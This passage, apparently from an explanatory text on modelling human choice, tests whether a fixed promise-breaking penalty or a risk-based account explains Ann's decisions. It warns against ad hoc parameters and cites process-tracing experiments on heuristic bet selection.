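| Break a promise for a certain reward | if the reward is above 11 | if the reward is above 6 |
| Try a plan with a 0.8 chance when she has promised nothing | if the reward is above 7.5 | if the reward is above 13.75 |

If Ann breaks a promise for a guaranteed 8, the penalty of 5 doesn't explain her choice, because it would make that act worth only 3. If she also turns down a plan that pays 10 with probability 0.8 when no promise is involved, she behaves as the second explanation predicts. If she breaks the promise but accepts that plan, both explanations are wrong.

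We could keep the penalty by saying it is 5 when the reward is uncertain and 1 when it is certain. Ann may feel this way, perhaps because breaking a promise for a gamble seems reckless to her. But we chose the 1 after seeing her choice, so it needs a separate test. It implies, for example, that she would break a promise for a certain 7.5 but not for a certain 6.5. If we add another number every time a prediction fails, we end up with a list of her choices, which is all the indicator gives us.

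Passing such tests would show that the calculation describes Ann's choices well, but she might still never subtract 5 from anything. To find out what steps she takes, we need a different kind of evidence. In one set of experiments that Lieder and Griffiths describe, participants chose between bets whose payoffs stayed hidden until they clicked on them, so the researchers could see which information people looked for and when they stopped. A computer program had calculated the best strategy for low-stakes choices in which one outcome was much more likely than the others. The strategy, which researchers hadn't described before, was to check only what each bet paid in the most likely case and take the first bet that paid enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used it on the kinds of problem for which the program had found it was best. For Ann, the comparable evidence would be whether she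 asks about the plan's odds once she remembers her promise.
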